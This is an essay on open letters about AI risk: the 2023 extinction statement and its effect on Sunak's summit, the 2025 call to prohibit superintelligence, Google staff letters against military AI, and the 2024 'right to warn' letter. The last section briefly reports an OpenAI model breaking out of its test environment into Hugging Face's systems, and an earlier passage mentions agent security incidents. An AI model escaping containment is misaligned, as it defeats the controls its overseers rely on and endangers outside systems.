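The statement cannot have started Sunak's concern. Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) and UKTN (2023) described him as more cautious in mid-May than before. The joint account of his meeting with the three company heads, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists existential threats among the subjects they discussed, six days before the statement appeared. All three men then signed the statement. The company leaders' private access to the prime minister is at least as good an explanation for the change in the government's view between March and 24 May as any public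 appeal.

Verdict (2023) attributed Sunak's "hasty reversal" to both the G7 talks and the extinction statement. But Dragoș Tudorache of the European Parliament thought Sunak had begun to warn about AI in earnest only after the pause letter in March. Tudorache was criticising a rival approach to regulation and had replied publicly to the pause letter, so he may have overestimated its importance.

The evidence that the statement influenced the decision to hold a summit is stronger, though still incomplete. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued eight days after the statement, mentions near the top that leading experts had warned the week before about a danger comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons. It then describes the G7's shared ambition on AI, talks at other international bodies and Sunak's meeting with the company heads, but does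 not give the date when officials began planning the summit. Eight days is a short time to conceive such an event and clear it for announcement at a meeting with the US president, so the statement more likely provided a public justification for the summit than the original idea.

In October, Sunak (2023) quoted the whole sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and argued that political leaders had a duty to act when "the biggest developers of this technology themselves" gave such warnings. This is the clearest official credit the statement received, and it rests on the companies' signatures rather than the professors'. Sunak also said that the danger was nothing to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never arise.

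He concluded from the warning that government needed its own ability to test AI models, because companies should not be left to assess their own. He announced the AI Safety Institute for this purpose. But he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Tudorache objected, telling ITPro Today (*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, 2023) that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". But the statement's signatories had not asked for a law, so Sunak could fully agree with the statement and still decline to propose one.

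On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023), the most prominent speech of the EU's political year. She used it to introduce a programme that was mostly in place. She urged members to finish the AI Act, which she had promised, before taking office, to propose, and announced that AI start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers. Her newer idea was an expert body to advise governments on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Sunak proposed something similar six weeks later. Neither of them said the idea came from the statement, which doesn't propose such a body.

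The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by countries including the United States and China, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and of problems aligning them with human intent. It does not use the word "extinction". A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post published as the text came out, noted that the declaration stopped short of any allusion to AI taking over or killing everyone, but still gave the wording a B+.

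The summit also produced a plan for Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, and a promise of further summits in South Korea and France. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) judged the package relatively limited in focus, but close to the best that anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. The new institute still tests models, and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The statement contributed some of the authority behind this change in government conduct, though the taskforce that became the institute already had its funding a month before the statement was published.

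The American response suggests that the 2023 statement had the most effect on officials who were already inclined to agree with it. When asked about it, the White House press secretary replied in general terms that the government had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. President Biden's executive order of 30 October focused on bias, displaced workers and national security, according to ITPro Today, while Sunak was talking about a loss of control. Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7.

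### Whose interests the warning served

The companies' signatures persuaded Sunak but made others suspicious. On the day of publication, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Critics reasoned that a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors and customers how powerful the product is. They also repeated the argument that talk of a future catastrophe distracts legislators from present harm. If legislators do act on the warning, they may require expensive licences that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot.

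Altman's conduct that month gave the critics some support. After asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the draft AI Act, the most advanced attempt at regulation, went too far. He soon backed down. Timnit Gebru, who had also criticised the pause letter, was unimpressed by warnings from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies concerned.

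The usual reply was that most signatories were academics with no company to promote. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address the harm AI was already causing, and Hendrycks said societies could manage several risks at once. Open Philanthropy, a foundation and the centre's main funder, added that people had been warning about AI since before the current companies existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

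These replies refute the claim that the whole statement was a publicity exercise, but not the complaint that companies could use a sincere warning written by others. Some readers also criticized the academics, suggesting that a professor who signs a sentence about extinction can feel responsible without having to change anything. This is unfair to people such as Hinton, who had given up a post at Google, but the statement's failure to commit its signatories to anything is a real weakness.

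On the eve of Sunak's speech, a panel of experts critical of the British government made a related complaint. They argued that the emphasis on existential risk had drawn attention away from harm already happening, Computer Weekly reported. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies the social effects of automated systems, has since argued that movements focused on the far future attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, although it says it takes long-term risks seriously.

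Nobody outside the companies can establish what their leaders intended, but the companies lost very little from the statement. They gained a reputation for candour and a place at an international summit, and the British government offered them testing by a new public body, with no law obliging them to take part.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Both conditions must hold, so neither scientific consensus nor public support alone would lift the prohibition. The statement sets no date for review, whereas the pause letter had asked for a pause of at least six months.

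The number of signatories rose quickly. On launch day, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) reported more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. The count soon passed 50,000 and later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō, a consumer campaign group that ran the same petition. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute put the total at 134,015, by which time the list had become partly a petition.

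The best-known signatories of the 2025 statement came from an unusually wide range of backgrounds. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. So did people from across American politics, including Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with President Trump, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

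The heads of the leading AI companies were missing from the signatories. The institute's launch announcement names dozens of supporters, but no chief executive or other current employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. Some employees may have signed, since the full list was open to anyone, but none who did was prominent enough in their company for the institute to advertise. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* pointed out that Altman and Suleyman had earlier acknowledged that such systems could threaten humanity's existence. Both had signed the 2023 statement. By Nolan's account, Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing superintelligence, so by signing, their leaders would have been calling for a ban on their own projects.

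### The accompanying poll

The institute released a national poll of Americans on the same day and used it to argue that the public had not agreed to what the companies were doing. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, the later date given on the institute's website), reports that only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

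The announcement gives these percentages but refers readers to the full results for the questions and the number of respondents. Hardin writes of scientific agreement, while Nolan reports that the same 64% want superintelligence to be "provably" safe, which is a much stricter standard. A question that makes safety the condition for going ahead also invites agreement, because few people will say they want an uncontrollable machine. It does not measure what respondents would give up in income, medical progress or national power to avoid one.

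Tegmark overstated the findings when he told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who supported the status quo from 100, which counts people who had no opinion and people who wanted a race with some rules as opponents. The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement, though it covers only the statement's scientific condition. It is higher than the roughly half of Americans who supported a pause on some AI research in 2023, but the questions differed too much to establish a trend.

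### Objections to the prohibition

Opponents complained that nobody could say precisely what the prohibition covered. The institute's own documents support this complaint, because they define superintelligence differently. The text above the statement describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system that beat every human at 60% of such tasks would meet only the second definition. A ban on creating superintelligence would also have to apply before a model is trained, but developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training. A regulator would need a substitute that can be measured in advance, such as computing power, and the statement does not suggest one.

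*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a sympathetic commentary written when the statement had 32,214 signatures, defends the statement's lack of detail. It interprets the statement as a principle that nobody should be allowed to take an action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. It argues that people can establish that they agree on this principle before they settle on a policy. That is a reasonable defence of the text as a way to create common knowledge, but it shifts the dispute to who estimates the chance and what counts as "substantial", which companies and their critics disagree about.

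The text also gives no details of enforcement, such as which government should impose the prohibition, who would inspect data centres or how anyone would measure scientific consensus and public support. Some opponents feared that a ban would drive research underground. Russell responded in the launch announcement that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think might cause extinction. On this reading, the prohibition resembles the rules for new medicines, which companies may not sell until they have shown them to be safe.

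Russell's comparison makes the demand sound more moderate, but it fits poorly with the word "prohibition" and with Tegmark's statement in the same announcement that experts wanted "to ban it". It also leaves out the second condition, strong public support, which a drug company does not need before selling a safe medicine. Two leading supporters described the 30-word sentence in nearly opposite ways on the day it appeared, so other signatories probably disagreed about its meaning too.

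The objection with the most political force was that if American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose a race that its security might depend on. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had centred his case against regulation on this race. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he accused Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to buy a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

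The gap between those figures is large, but it does not show that grants caused it. Americans and Chinese people also have different media, governments and recent experience of economic growth. Sacks accused AI-risk campaigners of damaging the industry's interests, whereas critics in 2023 had accused them of promoting those interests.

The supporters' best answer to the worry about China was that a country gains nothing by being first to build something it cannot control. Fry called superintelligence a power "that we could neither understand nor control", and Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, described it as a common challenge for all of humanity. In the payoff table's terms, they were claiming that the danger to the country that builds it outweighs the value of the lead, so stopping is the better choice whatever China does.

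If governments believed this, they would need little enforcement. If they think they could probably control the system, or might get most of the benefits just short of superintelligence, they face the original dilemma again. The institute also stressed that it did not want to slow AI in general and favoured controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. This makes the demand easier to meet, provided companies can build those tools without coming close to what the statement would prohibit.

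### The following year

Legislators took up the demand in September 2026, eleven months after the launch. The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the United States. No government had enacted a ban by early October 2026. Sobel's bill is evidence that the demand has reached the political agenda, but private members' bills seldom become law in Britain without the government's support.

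The statement probably helped, because the idea of a prohibition was much better known after October 2025 and the bills share its central aim. But the long interval before the bills weakens the case for giving it much of the credit. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents caused security incidents that led the company to halt some of its training, which gave legislators a more immediate reason to act. The bills' sponsors also did not yet span the coalition's political range. Bannon and Beck had signed the statement, but Sobel, Sanders and Casar all belong to the political left.

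The institute had more success with conservatives when it asked for less. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. A month earlier, the institute had begun a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. It also published the Pro-Human AI Declaration that spring, in which a broad coalition called in general terms for AI to serve people.

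None of the companies that Nolan named stopped pursuing superintelligence. Digital Watch had noted at the launch that Meta was using the word to promote its most ambitious models. In November 2025 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced his own superintelligence team and promised to keep its work under human control. That winter, five leading companies answered the institute's survey about their safety practices for the first time, a small gain in openness but not what the signatories had asked for.

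### Breadth of support and strength of demand

The simplest explanation for why the chief executives didn't sign in 2025 is that the text asked them to stop. But since 2023 the companies had also committed far more money, the US government had turned against regulation, and the Future of Life Institute had become more openly critical. The pause letter is a better comparison because it came only two months before the extinction statement. ChatGPT was equally famous in both months, and the scientific evidence was nearly the same. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the pause letter, which asked them to halt training, but they did sign the extinction statement, which asked them for nothing. Hinton also signed only the extinction statement, but he had left Google in between, so his case is weaker evidence.

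The call to prohibit superintelligence demanded more than the extinction statement, yet it attracted many more signatories, from a wider range of politics and professions. A stronger demand mainly deters the people who would have to meet it, and the prohibition's supporters did not have to give anything up. A bishop, a retired admiral or an actor loses no income if OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, and each could sign for a different reason, such as human dignity, national security or jobs.

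Both groups of organisers won agreement by leaving out detail. The Center for AI Safety proposed no action, which let it recruit the AI leaders it was addressing as signatories and gave Sunak the names he later cited. The Future of Life Institute proposed an ambitious action but did not specify who should take it, how to verify it or where the threshold lies. Legislators who wanted to adopt the proposal had to settle those questions themselves, and each answer could lose them some of the supporters who had agreed on the 30-word version.

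## Google employees' letters on military AI, 2018 to 2026

Employees of AI companies can withdraw their labour, unlike the actors, bishops and retired admirals who called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Google's staff appealed to management over military uses of AI in 2018, in 2024 and several times in 2026, all while Sundar Pichai was chief executive. Comparing these letters helps show what employees' leverage depends on, because the company and the subject stayed the same while the labour market, the competition and the government changed. Most of the letters began as internal documents and reached the public through the press, so they fit the definition of an open letter only loosely.

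### The 2018 letter against Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. The New York Times reported that the analysis could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Employees wrote to Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". In the part of the letter reprinted by South Asia Citizens Wire (2018), they demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology".

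The signatories also appealed to the company's interests, warning that Maven would "irreparably damage" Google's image. More than 3,100 employees had signed by 4 April 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a later count of over 4,000. The signatories included dozens of senior engineers.

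Google at first defended the contract, insisting that the military would use the technology for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. Diane Greene, who led its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a companywide meeting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. By mid-May more than a dozen employees had resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Asaro, and academics had published a letter supporting the protest. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

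On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But it still intended to work with the military, as one of the academics pointed out in casilli.fr's *Open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018).

Google therefore met neither demand in full. It let the contract run out rather than cancelling it at once, and it ruled out weapons but not all "warfare technology". Even so, the employees changed what the company did. Turner (2026), a research scientist who later resigned, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the new principles also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

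There is strong reason to credit the protest, because management defended Maven until employees made that difficult. The letter's effect is harder to separate from that of the resignations and the academics' support. The letter showed how many people objected, some of whom proved willing to resign.

### The 2024 letter at DeepMind and the end of the pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders got it to promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. But Google gradually drew DeepMind into its main business, and its cloud division sold services containing DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's.

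Nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate reports that militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. They wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict, but they linked to reports on Google's work for the Israeli military.

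The signatories argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers went against the AI Principles. The principles' 2018 wording gave them weak support because it did not rule out military customers. At a staff meeting in June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered that the company would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that cloud customers had to obey its terms of service. She was repeating existing policy and agreed to none of the three demands. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had met none of them. GZERO Media had largely expected this outcome because Google held military contracts worth billions of dollars.

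On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, after just under six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. By Turner's account, he argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and he later told staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still weighed benefits against harms. Turner replied that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. Whatever one thinks of Hassabis's reasons, Turner is right that the policy changed, because Google replaced a list of things it would never do with a promise to judge each case.

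Google could do this because nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge. The biologists' guidelines of 1976 had lasted partly because NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored them. The 2018 signatories had asked for a policy that Google would "enforce", but only the prospect of another large protest could hold the company to it, and that prospect had faded by 2025. Only 200 people had signed the DeepMind letter, compared with 4,000 for the 2018 letter, and management had rejected it without conceding anything.

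Google then took on more military work in stages. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters reported. That December Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models, and in March 2026 it announced AI agents for unclassified military work, leaving classified work as the only major step remaining.

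### The joint letter of February 2026

Anthropic, whose Claude models the US military already used, wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" and threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if the company did not agree by 27 February 2026. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*.

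They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes them on the Pentagon's approach: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." They added that this could only work "if none of us know where the others stand".

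The signatories recognised that the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma and tried to solve it by creating common knowledge. But each company needed to know what its rival's managers would do, and employees could reveal only their own views. An agreement between the two companies would also have left out others, such as Elon Musk's xAI, that were willing to supply the Pentagon.

More than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February. Two days later the numbers were 573 and 93, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* at nearly 1,000. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had almost 200,000 employees, and OpenAI had an estimated fewer than 10,000.

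The organisers checked that signatories were current employees but let them sign anonymously. About half of the first 450 did so, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anonymity probably attracted more signatures but weakened each one, since managers could not tell whether the people they most needed had signed.

Other groups made similar appeals that week. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had written to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's. Turner, who organised the petition, counted about 250 signatures. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* describes another letter asking Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and to be open about their contracts with immigration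 agencies.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the company the label it had threatened to use. Anthropic sued. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own deal for classified work on the day of the deadline. Sam Altman said he was confident that the contract would prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it.

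OpenAI's decision was unpopular with its staff and customers. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's work on hardware and robotics, left. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The letter deserves some credit for this promise because it made public what OpenAI's own employees considered unacceptable. But the boycott, which threatened revenue, explains the promise at least as well.

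Google did not sign a classified deal for another two months. In March, Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, in a report Turner quotes, found that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract after staff protests and because its employees had signed the brief. The Maven protest was still affecting Google's relations with the Pentagon eight years later, more than a year after the company withdrew its pledge. Turner recruited Dean and several others for the brief, so he has a personal stake in this explanation, but the newspaper's sources support it.

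### The letter to Pichai in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quotes their argument that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed.

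The demand was stricter than February's, because it also covered harmless work on classified networks. Turner signed although he thought this was the wrong place to draw the line. The demand had the advantage that staff could easily tell whether Google had complied, whereas they could never have checked how the military used a model on a classified network.

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter may have come too late, so its failure is weak evidence about what such letters can achieve. But Google's managers had known about the opposition since February. Turner writes that senior managers spent March assuring him that the company would not accept "all lawful use".

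According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract offered somewhat more protection, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

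Google did not answer the signatories directly. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and told the press it was glad to be part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the 2018 letter.

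### Why the later letters achieved less

The table shows how the letters rate on the four levels of effect. Because the letters were addressed to companies, "agenda" here means that managers took up the issue.

| Letter | Attention | Agenda | Commitment | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, on Maven | Wide coverage | Companywide meeting | AI Principles, narrower than the demand | Google left Maven |
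| May 2024, DeepMind | Coverage after a leak | Answer at a staff meeting | Nothing new | No change |
| February 2026, joint letter | Wide coverage | OpenAI's managers responded to the backlash | OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its deal | Both companies signed classified deals |
| April 2026, to Pichai | Wide coverage | Memo that did not mention the deal | None | Google signed the same day |

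Google employees mostly blame the labour market. One who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that companies now hoped AI could replace engineers. This fits the smaller number of signatures in 2026, but the labour market does not weaken all employees equally. Turner reckoned that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that losing ten leading researchers could do serious damage. Even so, scarce skills give employees leverage only if managers believe they will leave. The DeepMind staff who signed in 2024 got nothing, although employers in their field were competing for talent.

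Turner tried to use this kind of leverage through Dean, who was then helping to lead Gemini and had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted Dean to threaten Pichai with his resignation if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner believes Dean never did, since a threat would have secured at least some binding limits in the contract. That is only a guess, because Pichai could have refused. Dean left Google by early August, but there is no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

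The size of the contracts only partly explains Google's decisions. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, a fiftieth of the $10 billion contract it had stopped bidding for in 2018. Google might not have won that contract, so the comparison exaggerates what it gave up, but it still suggests that the company once accepted a larger potential loss for its principles. Google may have cared more about its future as a military supplier than about any one payment, especially while it was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government work.

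Competition better explains why Google signed. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms by then, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon reached similar agreements. Google's managers could argue that refusing would lose the company business without keeping AI out of classified systems. However, Anthropic faced the same rivals and refused, so competition made refusing harder but did not force Google to accept.

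Management had also become less tolerant of protest. In its early years Google encouraged employees to speak out. After Maven, according to the same former employee, it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired staff who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel. Google never announced the 2026 deal internally, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not know about the letter.

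IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes a departing engineer who said that people feared retaliation. The same fear had led AI employees in 2024 to demand protection for those who speak out. Google denies that staff lack safe ways to raise concerns. These changes help explain why fewer people signed, but not why management ignored those who did. Organising was still possible, as Turner showed by collecting about 250 names in a day or two.

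Politics had the clearest effect on the 2026 decision. Google lost some of the Pentagon's trust when it left Maven. When Anthropic refused in 2026, the Pentagon also tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Google sells cloud services to many government agencies and faced antitrust cases, so it had a lot to lose from a similar dispute. In terms of the payoff table in the first section, the government had penalized the company that held back.

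But the Pentagon's threats cannot explain why the 2024 letter failed or why Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, since both happened at least a year before the dispute with Anthropic. By then Google was already seeking more military contracts, and its staff had become less able to organise. The most plausible explanation is that management had already stopped fearing employee protest when the government gave it a strong reason not to refuse the Pentagon.

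### Resignations and a union

After the April deal, some employees tried to put pressure on Google by resigning. One was René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android's security. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported his reasons in June, and Turner left that month. In October, two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military work, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. These employees left one at a time and after Google had signed, so management never had to choose between the contract and a large group of valued staff.

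Liguori concluded that petitions were not enough. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year." DeepMind employees in Britain had already voted in the spring to seek union representation, hoping to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI, Fortune (2026) reported.

After talks with Google failed, two unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership and that Google would have to respect a ballot's result. The company says it has acted in good faith. Even if the unions win, British law would oblige Google to bargain with them only over pay, hours and holidays, so the company could still refuse to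 discuss its military customers. But a union could organise a strike over working conditions more easily than the signatories of a letter.

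## The 2024 letter asking for a right to warn

Some Google employees feared retaliation if they objected to military contracts, and people elsewhere in the industry feared it if they warned of dangers in the technology itself. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish insiders for speaking about risks. They did not ask any company to stop building or selling a product.

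### Who signed and why the law did not protect them

Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. Seven people gave their names, including the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton. The other six, four of whom still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which helped its credibility because readers could not check the six anonymous signatures.

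The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They said that until governments can oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But they wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" except to the companies that might be ignoring the problem.

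Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. Suppose an engineer believes her company has not tested a new model enough to know whether it could help someone attack a power grid. If no law requires such tests, she has no violation to report, and the company may be free to fire her for speaking out.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that US federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public only if they work for the government. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have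 protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

### The four demands

The signatories asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks. They also asked companies not to punish critics by interfering with any "vested economic benefit", such as shares an employee has already earned.

They also wanted companies to give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The anonymity had to be verifiable, so that employees would not have to take the company's word for it.

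The letter also called for "a culture of open criticism", in which employees could raise concerns with both the public and those three bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets.

The most far-reaching demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary, and should raise concerns through the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they thought employees should be free to go to the public.

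Outsiders could check some of these demands much more easily than others. A departing employee can see whether a contract forbids criticism, and staff can see whether an anonymous channel exists, but nobody can check in the same way whether a company has an open culture.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

OpenAI made its main concession on criticism before the letter appeared. The company had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. The news site Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused, and according to Sayidali and colleagues he risked nearly $2 million.

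| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About April | OpenAI noticed the clause on equity, according to its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon |
| 17 May | Vox reported on the agreements |
| 18 May | Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity |
| 22 May | Vox published leaked documents signed by executives, and Altman answered questions at a staff meeting |
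| 23 May | OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and began releasing former employees from the agreements |
| 4 June | *The signatories published their letter* |

In the memo of 23 May, OpenAI assured former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. The company also told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It would release former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that a majority of past employees, not all, would be free to speak. It is hard to know how many remained bound, because some could not safely say so.

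The argument about who was responsible continued after Altman apologized. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that he "did not know this was happening". But Gizmodo took the leak as a sign that he had known. Business Insider described incorporation documents from April 2023 that carried his signature, though he could have signed such long legal documents without reading every clause.

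The evidence against Kwon's account is stronger. Vox, as Hasnain quotes it, found his signature on a separation letter that plainly told the employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the equity. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

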